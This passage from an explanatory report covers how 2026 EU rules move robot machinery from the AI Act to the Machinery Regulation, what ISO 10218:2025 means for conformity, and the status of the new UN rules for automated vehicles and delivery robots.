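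For robots, this rule no longer applies directly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where product laws replace most of the Act's own requirements. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer can't avoid these requirements by calling an AI system a convenience feature, because a system whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component. A robot that is high-risk for another reason, such as facial identification, may have to meet the AI Act's own rules from 2 December 2027.

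ISO 10218:2025 contains the separation formula and the requirements for stopping times and wireless pendants described earlier. In the EU, following a standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal lists that standard under the relevant law, so a buyer should check the listing as well as the certificate.

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated road vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules aren't yet law, despite the headline of UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the agreement that they had six months to object. The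 regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and a country that objects in time isn't bound by it.

In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) also describe a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a status report in which expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own category. A robot that carries parcels from a warehouse to a customer's door could therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation inside the building and to whatever rules the city has made once it is on the street.
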